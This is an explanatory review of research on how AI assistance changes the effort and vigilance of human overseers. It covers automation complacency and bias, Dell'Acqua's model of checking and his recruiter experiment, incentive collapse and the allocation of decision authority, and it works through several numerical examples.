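# How AI assistance affects the effort and vigilance of expert human overseers

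## What an expert overseer does and where effort enters

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system produces and correcting it when it goes wrong. Hospitals and employers rely on it, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes it a legal duty for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention aimed at reducing the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They judge its effectiveness by how much it makes harm less likely and less severe.

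One of their examples comes from radiology. An AI tool analyses head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. The radiologist reads the scan with this output on screen. If the tool marks nothing, the radiologist can examine every image as though the tool did not exist, or glance at a few and sign the report. Both approaches nearly always lead to the same report, because the tool is nearly always right. But if the tool has missed a bleed, the full reading is more likely to catch it.

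The radiologist is an *overseer*, a person responsible for catching and correcting an AI system's errors. She is also the tool's user, since one person can fill several roles in Gaube and colleagues' framework. Her two readings differ in *effort*, the attention, time and information-gathering that an overseer puts into a case. Researchers usually measure effort in seconds, clicks or sources opened.

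### Reviewing, working jointly and judging

Some overseers review work that an AI has already finished. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI's grading of student tests. The experts had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, which left under 15 seconds per answer if they checked them all. Many tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's weak spots or concentrate on borderline grades.

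Other overseers produce the work together with the AI, like the radiologist who reads with the highlights in view, or a programmer who directs a coding agent, an AI system that carries out many steps by itself. Users approve an agent's actions along the way, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop attending closely to what they approve. In joint work, the overseer's effort goes into both making the product and checking the AI's share of it, so a fall in effort is hard to interpret. The overseer may be working less on a case because the AI has already done part of the work, which is called *effort substitution* or, by some economists, effort crowd-out. This differs from *motivation crowding-out*, in which outside help, pay or monitoring weakens a person's own reasons to do a task well.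 Someone who substitutes effort may care as much as ever whether the answer is right.

A *judge* is an overseer whose verdicts train or evaluate an AI. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes a common case, in which a model proposes a label for an image or a text and a human annotator confirms or corrects it. A wrong label that a radiologist misses harms one patient, while one that a judge misses enters a later model's training data or makes a bad model look good. The judge's role matters most in *scalable oversight*, the family of methods that use AI assistance to let people judge AI work they could not judge well unaided.

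### How an error gets through

Yin and colleagues write the basic relation in a form that fits all of these roles. Let p be the probability that the AI's answer is wrong. The overseer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, and q(e) is the probability that this effort catches and corrects an error, given that there is one. At zero effort she simply submits the AI's answer. An error survives only if the AI makes it and the overseer misses it, so it survives with probability

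p(1 − q(e)).

The accuracy of the final answer is 1 minus that. More effort raises q, but by less and less, and each additional unit of effort is harder to exert than the last.

Suppose a tool makes 50 errors on 1,000 scans, an error rate of 5%. A careful reader who catches 80% of the errors (q = 0.8) lets 10 through, and a hurried one who catches 40% (q = 0.4) lets 30 through. With a tool that is wrong on only 1% of the scans, the careful reader lets 2 errors through and the hurried one 6, so hurrying adds 4 missed errors instead of 20. But a reader who stops checking lets all 10 of the better tool's errors through, as many as the careful reader missed with the worse tool, and the entire improvement is lost.

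The symbol q covers much besides effort. Faas and colleagues take four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work, and only the last is clearly about willingness: she has the means to intervene, knows enough to recognise a problem, is in control of herself (not exhausted, for instance), and wants to do the job properly.

The formula also assumes that the overseer never overturns a correct answer. Let f be the share of correct AI answers that she does overturn. On a yes-or-no question, the rate of wrong final answers is then p(1 − q(e)) + (1 − p)f. With the better tool, and with q = 0.8 and f = 2%, she removes 8 errors from the 1,000 scans and adds about 20. Signing everything unread would leave fewer errors, though not necessarily less harm, since a missed bleed can be far worse than a false alarm. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) therefore borrows two quantities from signal detection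 theory. *Sensitivity* is how well the overseer tells flawed answers from sound ones. The *criterion* is how much evidence of a problem she needs before she rejects an answer. She can catch more errors just by rejecting more answers of both kinds, which lowers her criterion without improving her sensitivity.

### When checking less is a failure

AI tools are often meant to reduce effort. If an AI is wrong on 1% of cases, a check that catches 80% of its errors finds one in every 125 cases. At two minutes a case, each error caught takes a little over four hours of expert time. That is too long to spend finding a misfiled invoice, but probably worthwhile for a bleed in the brain. Where errors are rare and do little harm, an overseer who checks less saves time that she can use better elsewhere. Organisations can apply the same reasoning through *selective automation*, in which the AI decides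 the cases where it is confident and people decide the rest.

Reduced checking becomes a failure when the overseer gains less from checking than the people who rely on the check. A radiologist spends two minutes checking, but most of the benefit goes to the patient. She benefits only in the rare case where she catches an error, and only through its effect on her pay, liability, reputation and conscience. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that vigilance takes effort, and that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate as AI improves, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. The extreme case is *incentive collapse*, in which pay that depends only on final accuracy must grow without limit to sustain checking as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

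The time an overseer spends per case is not enough to judge whether oversight has failed. One also needs to know the error rate, how much harm an error causes and who bears that harm.

### Where the worry comes from

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this concern about process plants and flight decks long before modern AI, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). A company automates a process because the machine controls it better than the operator can, and then asks the operator to make sure the machine is working. Bainbridge doubted that anyone could do this for long. Citing studies of *vigilance*, the readiness to notice an error over a long run of mostly error-free cases, she concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log would not help, since people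 can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also expected skill to decline, because the first people to monitor an automated plant had once run it by hand and their successors would not have that experience.

Her paper drew on other people's studies. A decade later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported an experiment. Forty people worked at a simulated flight task in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine failed. Its reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those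 whose routine varied. This was early evidence for *automation complacency*, which means monitoring a machine less closely than its error rate and the stakes call for.

When monitoring was the only task, though, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This is somewhat at odds with Bainbridge's half-hour limit, although the sessions were no longer than that. It suggests that the difficulty was in watching a steady machine while busy with something else.

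Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied the related problem of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flight task, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid did not announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid gave wrong instructions on six other events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the gauges in front of them were always right and that the aid could be wrong. Over all 100 events, the group with the aid still gave more correct responses on average, 88.67 compared with 83.68.

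A second experiment tested ways to reduce two kinds of error: following wrong instructions and missing events. Neither working with a partner nor seeing an on-screen prompt to verify reduced either one. Training students about automation bias reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 of six to 2.59, but did not reduce the number of events they missed.

Results from students working for course credit may not apply to experts such as radiologists. However, a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that experts also show both complacency and automation bias, and that practice does not eliminate complacency.

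### Four explanations for one missed error

Suppose the radiologist signs off a scan on which the tool missed a bleed. She may not have looked. She may have looked and seen something faint, but dismissed it because the tool hadn't flagged it. She may have believed that the tool almost never misses. Or she may have been unable to recognise the bleed however hard she tried. She could only have caught it if it was visible, and Gaube and colleagues list the availability of information as a condition of monitoring, ahead of noticing it and interpreting it. The record is the same in each case, but the remedies differ greatly.

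| Explanation | What went wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little effort | She did not examine the evidence | Time, clicks and sources opened fall when the AI's answer is present; a larger reward for catching errors restores them |
| Distorted reading | She examined the evidence and misweighed it | Search stays the same, but her verdict moves toward the AI's by more than its accuracy justifies |
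| Too much trust | She thought the AI more accurate than it is | Her estimate of its error rate is too low; telling her the true rate increases checking |
| Lack of skill | She could not have recognised the error | She misses it without the AI too, given ample time |

Misreading an AI's output is easy to mistake for laziness. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models one form of misreading, correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's output as new evidence even though it rests largely on information she has already used. In that model, a sufficiently capable AI does better alone than with a person who makes this mistake, while a person who combines the evidence correctly always improves on the AI alone. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which high-quality AI predictions failed to make radiologists more accurate because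 the radiologists gave the AI's signals the wrong weight.

An overseer's trust in an AI affects how much effort she puts into checking it, but misplaced trust needs a different remedy from weak motivation. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines workers who misperceive what an AI can do and set their effort accordingly. Someone who thinks the error rate is 1% when it is 5% may be checking exactly as much as 1% would warrant. Telling her the correct rate would help more than offering her a bonus.

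In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) warn against treating complacency as the default explanation. They had studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. It reduced errors for some readers on some cases and increased them for others, and it could bias readers even when they said they mistrusted it. One explanation they propose doesn't involve over-reliance. A more sensitive tool usually produces more false prompts, and readers search the rest of the image less well because they spend time explaining each one away. Another is that readers raise their threshold for recalling patients, so a reader who would have recalled a borderline patient waits to see whether the software marks anything.

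The law has mostly addressed misplaced trust. Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act, quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), calls for overseers to stay aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Awareness might correct misplaced trust, but it does not make checking worth the effort. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) adds that the Act puts this duty on the companies that provide AI systems, while the organisations that deploy them control many of the motivational and organisational causes of over-reliance.

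In Skitka's first experiment, lack of skill cannot explain the missed events, because students without the aid caught nearly all of them. The students also did not overrate the aid on average. They estimated its reliability in announcing events at about 81%, when the true figure was 94%. That leaves effort and distorted reading, which the experiment's ordinary measurements cannot separate. The two groups reported equal effort, but the questions asked whether they had tried to track better and respond faster, not whether they had checked the gauges against the aid.

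Direct records of search and *planted errors* would have helped. Planted errors, also called sentinel tasks, are cases with a known answer and a deliberately wrong AI output, which an experimenter or employer inserts to test and reward checking. They show whether an overseer who spends less time also catches fewer errors, or is just quicker because the AI points her to the right place. Bainbridge warned that if a computer's failure rate were raised artificially to keep operators alert, they would stop trusting the system. A study that plants many errors may therefore find more checking than the same overseer would do at work.

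## Why a more accurate AI makes checking less worthwhile

If overseers miss errors because they put in too little effort, a more accurate AI can make their oversight worse, because each check takes as long as before but finds an error less often. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the mental effort of verifying an answer against what they expect to gain from it. In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a more accurate AI can make the joint decisions of the person and the AI less accurate, even though the person is not mistaken about the AI and acts sensibly.

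### The decision to check

A recruiter must decide whether to hire a candidate, who is either good or bad. Before she sees anything, the probability that the candidate is good is π. An AI reads the application and gives a signal s between 0 and 1, and a high signal points to a good candidate. Signals for good candidates have the density a·s^(a−1), and signals for bad ones have the density a·(1−s)^(a−1), where a is the AI's precision. At a = 1, both densities are flat and the signal carries no information. As a grows, the signals of good candidates cluster near 1 and those of bad candidates near 0.

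Bayes' rule turns the signal into a posterior, the probability that the candidate is good given s:

P(good | s) = π·s^(a−1) / [π·s^(a−1) + (1−π)·(1−s)^(a−1)].

The recruiter can follow the AI, hiring when the posterior is above one half and rejecting when it is below, or she can check and learn the truth. A correct decision is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0. Checking reduces her payoff by C, which is between 0 and 1/2, so it always brings her 1 − C. Following the AI brings her the probability that the AI is right about this candidate. If C is 0.1 and the posterior is 0.97, following is worth 0.97 and checking 0.90, so she doesn't check. If the posterior is 0.7, following is worth only 0.7, so she checks. In general, she checks only when the posterior lies between C and 1 − C.

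A more precise AI pushes posteriors towards 0 and 1, so fewer candidates fall inside the band where checking is worthwhile. Dell'Acqua's main theorem is that joint accuracy is U-shaped in the AI's precision. A useless AI (a = 1) leaves the recruiter in doubt about everyone, so she checks everyone and is always right. An infinitely precise AI is always right without her. Anywhere in between, she leaves some candidates unchecked and gets some of those wrong.

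### A worked example

Dell'Acqua proves this without numbers, but a numerical example can illustrate it. Suppose good and bad candidates are equally common and C = 0.1. The posterior odds of good to bad are (s/(1−s))^(a−1), and the recruiter checks when they lie between 1 to 9 and 9 to 1. At a = 2, the odds are 1 to 9 at s = 0.1 and 9 to 1 at s = 0.9, so she checks every signal between those two values.

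She wrongly rejects a candidate who is good but has a signal below the lower cut-off, L, which happens with probability ½·L^a. By symmetry, she wrongly hires a bad candidate with the same probability. She and the AI together therefore err with probability L^a, and she checks a share (1−L)^a − L^a of all candidates. The AI alone errs with probability (½)^a.

| Precision a | AI alone is right | Signals she checks | Share checked | Error rate among unchecked | Joint accuracy | Her payoff |
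|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | all | 100% | none unchecked | 100% | 0.900 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.10 to 0.90 | 80% | 5.0% | 99.0% | 0.910 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.25 to 0.75 | 41% | 2.6% | 98.4% | 0.944 |
| 4 | 93.75% | 0.325 to 0.675 | 20% | 1.4% | 98.9% | 0.969 |
| 6 | 98.4% | 0.39 to 0.61 | 5% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0.992 |

The rate of missed errors is the share of candidates she leaves unchecked multiplied by the error rate among them. Between a = 2 and a = 3, the unchecked share triples, from 20% to 59%, while the error rate among those candidates only halves, so missed errors rise from 10 to about 16 per 1,000 candidates. Between a = 3 and a = 4, the unchecked share grows by only about a third and the error rate nearly halves again, so missed errors fall to 11. They keep falling beyond a = 4 because the unchecked share cannot exceed 100%, while the error rate can keep falling towards zero.

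Joint accuracy is lowest near a = 2.8, where the AI alone is right about 85% of the time. The AI has to be right almost 95% of the time before the pair does as well as it did with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Still, the dip is shallow, and the pair is more accurate than the AI alone at every finite level of precision.

### Who gains and who loses

The last column of the table is joint accuracy minus the effort of checking, and it rises with each row. This doesn't depend on the numbers chosen, because in this model a higher *a* makes the signal more informative for any purpose, and someone who is free to use a signal as she likes cannot end up worse off when it becomes more informative. The recruiter who checks half as often with the better tool is doing what is best for her.

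Other people may be worse off. When a rises from 2 to 3, she makes about 394 fewer checks per 1,000 candidates, which saves 39.4 units at 0.1 each, but she lets through 5.6 more errors. An employer who pays for her time loses overall if an error harms it more than seven times as much as it harms her. A rejected candidate, like the radiologist's patient, gains nothing from the saved checks and is worse off with any fall in accuracy.

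Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this gap in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. Their worker chooses whether to delegate a task to an AI and how hard to verify the result. Verification catches only some errors, and the worker may also fail when redoing the task. In their illustration, succeeding rather than failing is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand, and the AI 65%. Suppose manual work takes 2 units of the worker's effort, and the worker is too poor at spotting errors for verification to be worthwhile. The worker then delegates without checking the result, because this saves 2 units of effort and loses only 1.4 in expected success. The institution loses 2.6 units in expected success and gains only 0.6 from the saved effort, because it gives the worker's effort 30% weight.

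In the same model, giving workers an AI makes good verifiers more valuable to the institution and can make weak verifiers less valuable. The change can be abrupt because a worker's payoff is linear in the share of work delegated, so the best choice is usually to delegate everything or nothing. A more capable AI can lead more weak verifiers to delegate, which lowers the quality of their work.

Huang and colleagues also show how real data could supply values for their model, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the expert labels on 17 cases when working alone and on 15 with the AI's help, and spent about a third less time per case when assisted. The AI itself matched the labels on 14 cases. These results fit the pattern the model describes, but the clinician's two-case drop in accuracy could easily be chance.

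### Changing the assumptions

In the worked example, the AI reports how sure it is. If it gave only a yes or no, the recruiter couldn't tell doubtful candidates from clear ones, so she would check everyone when the AI's overall error rate was above C and no one when it was below. With C = 0.1, joint decisions would be perfect with an AI that is right 89% of the time, but only 91% accurate with one that is right 91% of the time. When the AI reports its confidence, joint accuracy dips only slightly, as the table shows.

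The model also assumes that a check always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is unrealistic, and expects a J-shaped curve instead of a U when checks are imperfect. The example fits that expectation. If a check is right 95% of the time, the recruiter checks only when the AI's chance of being wrong exceeds 15%, which is the cost of checking plus the check's own error rate. Joint accuracy is then 95% with a useless AI, 94.3% at a = 2, 95.8% at a = 3 and 97.6% at a = 4. The dip shrinks to less than a percentage point and occurs with weaker tools, and accuracy no longer falls between a = 2 and a = 3. Fallible overseers therefore gain more from better AI than the original model implies.

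The effort a check takes matters even more. In Dell'Acqua's model, the recruiter spends effort C to learn the whole truth, whether she starts out 60% sure or 95% sure. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, instead make the effort depend on how much uncertainty the check removes, so checking takes little effort once the AI has nearly settled the question. They prove that under this assumption AI advice never lowers the quality of the final decision when there are only two possible truths. Dell'Acqua's problem has only two, a good candidate or a bad one, so the dip in decision quality in that model must come from the fixed effort.

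Whether checking gets easier as the AI becomes more accurate depends on the work. Reading every image of a head CT takes about as long whether the tool gives a 90% or 99% probability that there is no bleed. Confirming one cited fact may take less effort if the AI points to the right page. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that verifying highly accurate output can take more effort, because human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. That extra effort would deepen the dip.

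The U-shape also appears only if the recruiter would have checked without the AI, which means a prior between C and 1 − C. Suppose only 5% of candidates are good and C is still 0.1. Without an AI, she rejects everyone unread and is right 95% of the time. With an AI of precision 2, a high signal makes some candidates worth checking. She checks about 12% of all candidates, and joint accuracy rises to 97.7%. At a = 3 it reaches 98.9%, with no dip on the way. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2020) find something similar in a model of limited attention, where even a highly accurate machine can lead people to put in more effort. This happens when they are most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking.

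This exception probably doesn't apply to the radiologist. Bleeds are rare, but missing one is so much worse than a false alarm that she would read every scan if she had no tool. The tool can therefore only reduce how much she checks.

#### When the overseer misjudges the AI

Dell'Acqua's second theorem drops the assumption that the recruiter knows exactly how good her AI is, and shows that undue distrust makes joint decisions more accurate. Suppose the AI has precision 4 but she believes it has precision 3. She uses the wider band that suits the weaker tool and checks 31% of candidates instead of 20%. Joint accuracy rises from 98.9% to 99.6%, but her own payoff falls slightly, from 0.969 to 0.965, because by her own standard she now checks too much. If she instead believes an AI of precision 3 has precision 4, accuracy falls from 98.4% to 96.6%, and her payoff falls too.

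As Dell'Acqua points out, the theorem depends on perfect checks, because a person who is always right after checking can never do harm by checking too often. When checks are 95% reliable, a little distrust still helps. A person who mistakes an AI of precision 4 for one of precision 3 raises accuracy from 97.6% to 98.0%, but mistaking it for one of precision 2 lowers accuracy to 97.3%, because she then overrides many answers that were more reliable than her own. In Huang and colleagues' model, people who underestimate the AI do more work by hand, which reduces both the losses and the gains from having it.

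Making an AI harder to interpret can have an effect similar to distrust. *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024) shows that an uninterpretable AI can make an additional signal seem more valuable to the decision maker, who then works harder and decides more accurately. But keeping overseers uninformed about a tool so that they check it more would be a strange design goal, and an overseer who later learns the tool's true accuracy will lose the extra motivation.

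#### When the stakes change

A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter however accurate the AI is. Doubling that stake has the same effect on her choice as halving C. At a = 3, it raises the share of candidates she checks from 41% to 53% and cuts errors from about 16 per 1,000 to between 6 and 7. Raising her stake therefore makes her check more, but each improvement in the AI weakens the effect. To keep her checking 80% of candidates as the AI's accuracy rises from 75%, her stake would have to be about 17 times the original at 87.5% accuracy and about 530 times the original at 93.75%. No employer would want that many checks on such an accurate tool, but the same arithmetic leads to the incentive collapse that Yin and colleagues describe for pay based on final accuracy.

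### Who should have the last word

A person's stake in a decision can also depend on her authority over it. She has more reason to inform herself if her judgement decides the matter than if it counts only when the AI has nothing to offer. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, ask when an organisation should let the AI decide and when it should let an employee decide.

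In the model, the AI finds the organisation's best option with probability E. The employee learns what the options are worth with probability e, which represents her effort, and would then choose her own favourite. Her favourite gives the organisation a fraction α of what its best option would give, while the AI's choice gives her a fraction β of what her favourite would. If neither the AI nor the employee learns anything, no option is chosen and the organisation and the employee both get zero.

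When the AI has authority, the employee's effort matters only if the AI found nothing, so the return on her effort is proportional to 1 − E. When she has authority, her effort also lets her replace the AI's choice with her own, so the return is proportional to 1 − Eβ, which is at least as large because β is at most 1. A better AI reduces her effort in both cases, but the reduction is smaller when she has authority, unless she is indifferent between her own choice and the AI's.

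Suppose the AI has a probability E = 0.5 of finding the organisation's best option, and the overseer's probability of finding her own favourite equals her effort, e. Her favourite gives the organisation α = 0.9 of the value of its best option, and the organisation's best option gives her β = 0.8 of the value of her favourite. Her favourite is worth 1 to her, and effort reduces her payoff by e²/2. She puts in effort of 0.6 if she has authority and 0.5 if the AI does. The organisation gets 74% of the value of its best option in the first case and 72.5% in the second. Although the AI's choices are better for the organisation than hers, it does slightly better by letting her decide because she finds a good option more often.

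With no AI, the employee would put in full effort and the organisation would get 90%. If the AI has authority, E has to reach about 0.89 before the organisation is back at that level. This is another U-shape, this time from a model that doesn't assume finding the truth takes a fixed amount of effort. But Athey and colleagues prove that the organisation always prefers the better AI if the employee's interests are far enough from its own or if her effort responds only weakly to the AI.

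Where effort does respond strongly, the model favours two odd designs. One is an "unreliable" AI, which has authority but is less capable than it could be, so that people keep working. The other is an "antagonistic" AI, which leaves the decision to the employee but makes recommendations she dislikes. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) illustrates the second with a biased hiring manager. Faced with an unbiased AI, he works harder, reading every application to find arguments for the people he prefers, and the organisation's hiring is still biased.

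Deliberately making a tool less accurate also means that it gets some cases wrong that the better tool would have got right. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much less effort people make when the tool is better, which is an empirical question. Dell'Acqua found that recruiters who worked with a better AI were less accurate, so it is at least possible for effort to fall enough to outweigh the better tool's advantage.

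### When assistance harms, and when the AI should work alone

When there are more than two possible truths, an AI's advice can make decisions worse, even if checking takes less effort as uncertainty falls. Chen and colleagues give the example of a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a severe case (10%), have a mild case (30%) or be harmed by the treatment (60%). Treating is worth 3, 1 and −3 respectively, and not treating is worth 0. Without an AI, the doctor orders some tests before deciding. If an AI identifies the severe cases perfectly, the doctor treats those patients at once. The doctor neither tests nor treats the rest, because treatment would harm two thirds of them, so the mild cases go untreated.

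The mild cases lose out, because testing would have found some of them. The average value of the treatment decisions falls by 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300, yet the doctor's own payoff, after the cost of testing, rises from 0.120 to 0.300. The AI made no errors in this example and the doctor used its output correctly, so planting errors would not reveal the problem. An audit would have to look at which tests the doctor had stopped ordering, which is why Chen and colleagues recommend recording follow-up tests and record reviews. They also prove that wherever some signal does this kind of harm, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them.

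Similar losses can arise when people produce work with an AI instead of checking its answers. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, model a worker whose output depends on effort, skill and the AI's contribution. If the AI always works, improving it reduces the worker's effort but not their output. If it sometimes fails, increasing what it contributes when it works, without changing how often it fails, can lower average output, because the worker puts in less effort and so produces less when the AI fails. Whether this loss outweighs the gain depends on how quickly the returns to additional input diminish.

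None of these results favours removing the person. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* makes a case for full automation, but that case assumes people double-count evidence they share with the AI. How strong it is depends on the overlap, the fraction of the AI's information that the person already has. Even a weak AI helps a person who double-counts if the overlap is below one half, but it makes her decisions worse if the overlap is above that. In one of the paper's examples, the overlap is 67% and the person's own information is as precise as what was known beforehand. An AI less than about 0.7 times as precise as she is then harms her decisions, one between about 0.7 and 1.1 times as precise improves them, and a more precise one does better alone. If the overlap is above 75% in the same setting, the two together are never best, however precise the AI is.

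In Dell'Acqua's model, unlike that one, the person's time counts against the benefit of checking, and she chooses her effort. At a = 6 in the worked example, the AI alone makes about 16 errors per 1,000 candidates, and the recruiter removes 12 of them with only 47 checks. She finds about one error for every four checks, far more than she would by checking at random, but only because the signal shows her which cases are doubtful. She will never check a confident error, where a good candidate has a signal near 0.

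## Recruiters given a better or a worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested the model's central prediction on 181 professional recruiters from an online freelancing platform. All had worked in recruitment for at least a year, and they charged $40.25 an hour on average. Each decided which of 44 applicants to interview for a software engineering job, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an OECD survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics, so every decision had a known right answer. Recruiters saw one applicant at a time, starting with a name and buttons that opened sections of the CV. The software counted the recruiters' clicks and recorded how long they took.

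The experiment randomly assigned each recruiter to work with no AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. The two imperfect AIs came from an earlier study in which about 400 software engineers wrote algorithms to predict the same mathematics scores. The better one was the best of those algorithms, and the worse one combined two that ranked in the middle. The perfect AI reported the true answer. Recruiters read a description of their AI that included its accuracy, which was given as more than 99% for the perfect AI.

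Everyone judged the first four applications without help and the next eight with whatever AI they had been assigned. After each of these 12, they learned whether they had been right, and mistakes did not affect their pay. The remaining 32 applications counted toward the bonus, and recruiters received no feedback on them. Recruiters earned an hour's pay at their usual rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 people who failed an attention check, which left 162 recruiters and 5,184 scored decisions. The results are consistent when those 19 are included.

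### More time with the worse AI

The figures below add the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters without one.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| AI's advice followed | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
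| Confidence-weighted score (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the worse AI spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than those with no AI, and about 11 seconds longer than those with the better AI (p < 0.01 for both). Neither the better AI nor the perfect one changed the time significantly compared with no AI. The number of clicks, which open sections of a CV, did not differ significantly between any of the groups, so recruiters with the worse AI spent longer on about the same number of sections.

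Recruiters with the better AI worked about as long as recruiters with no AI, while those with the worse AI took longer, which doesn't quite match the title *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. In the model, a recruiter checks most when she has no useful AI, so the worse AI should also have reduced her effort, only by less. Perhaps it takes extra time to weigh one's own opinion against advice that is often wrong. The results for the perfect AI are also hard to explain with the model. Recruiters who believed that it was right more than 99% of the time had almost nothing to gain from checking, yet they still spent 19 seconds and eight clicks on each application.

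Dell'Acqua also writes that recruiters with the worse AI learned to work with it and improved, and HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* repeats the claim. The results for the two halves of the scored phase give this claim little support. Compared with no AI, the worse AI raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points in the first half and 3.1 in the second. Recruiters without an AI improved too, from 70.9% to 73.8%. Recruiters with the worse AI spent 12.5 seconds longer per application than those without an AI in the first half, but only 7.8 seconds longer in the second, so they may have become more efficient. If they learned anything else about their AI, they probably did so during practice.

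### A small gap in accuracy

Recruiters given the worse AI made a share of correct decisions one percentage point higher than those given the better AI, a difference that is far from significant (p = 0.52). Compared with no AI, the worse AI's gain of 3.1 points is significant and the better AI's gain of 2.1 points is not, but this does not show that the worse AI was more helpful.

The evidence for a real difference comes from the confidence-weighted score. Recruiters rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5, and Dell'Acqua combined this rating with whether the decision was right to make a scale from 1 (wrong with extreme confidence) to 10 (right with extreme confidence). Recruiters given the worse AI scored 0.21 points higher than those given the better one, with a p-value of 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustment for experience and initial accuracy.

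Most of that lead must come from differences in confidence. Turning a wrong decision into a right one adds at most 9 points to that decision's score, so one more correct decision per 100 raises the average by at most 0.09 points. The rest of the lead arises because recruiters with the worse AI were more confident when they were right, or less confident when they were wrong. An overseer who knows when to doubt herself is valuable if her doubts lead to a second look, but that doesn't mean she has caught more errors.

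Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from these results and would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert. The better AI was right about 85% of the time, so recruiters who always followed it would have been about ten percentage points more accurate than those in the experiment. Recruiters with the better AI made slightly better decisions than those with none, though the difference was not significant. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, in a passage that Collins quotes, incorrectly describes their decisions as worse.

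How often recruiters followed the AI and how often they were right together give a rough idea of what their overrides achieved. Suppose the better AI was right on exactly 85 of every 100 scored applications. Recruiters followed it on 74 and were right on 74, so they must have corrected about 8 of its 15 errors and overturned about 18 of its 85 correct answers. They could not have caught half of the errors if they had stopped looking. They were less accurate than the AI because fewer than one in three of their overrides was right.

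For the worse AI, the same arithmetic implies that recruiters corrected about 24 of its 25 errors and overturned about 23 of its 75 correct answers. This is strange, because if they had ignored the AI completely, and their mistakes had been unrelated to its mistakes, they would still have agreed with it about 61% of the time, more than the reported 53%. The AI may have erred almost only on applicants whom people found easy, but that would be a remarkable coincidence, so the 53% figure may be unreliable.

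#### What the recruiters knew about their AI

Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two imperfect AIs differed in wording as well as in the percentage. The better AI was described as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes" on close calls, and the worse AI as performing "well" with "some mistakes". Collins suspects that people hardly react to the difference between 75% and 85%, and that some of this wording may have caused the difference in recruiters' behavior. Recruiters could not have learned much about the difference in accuracy from the practice phase, because over eight applications the better AI makes about one error on average and the worse AI two.

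If the wording was responsible, an employer could keep the better AI and describe its mistakes more bluntly. Collins proposes an experiment that mixes the descriptions. He expects the difference in accuracy to disappear on replication but is more optimistic about the difference in time. These expectations seem reasonable, because the extra ten seconds are about three and a half times their standard error, while the accuracy result is borderline on one measure and absent on the other.

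A more basic problem is that the recruiters, working alone, were right only 72% of the time, less often than either AI. In the model, by contrast, a check always reveals the truth. Unless a recruiter could tell which cases the AI was likely to get wrong, she would usually have done best to accept its advice. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a radiologist who could see the missed bleed if she looked. It provides better evidence about overseers who are less accurate than the system they oversee.

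### Following the AI or working less

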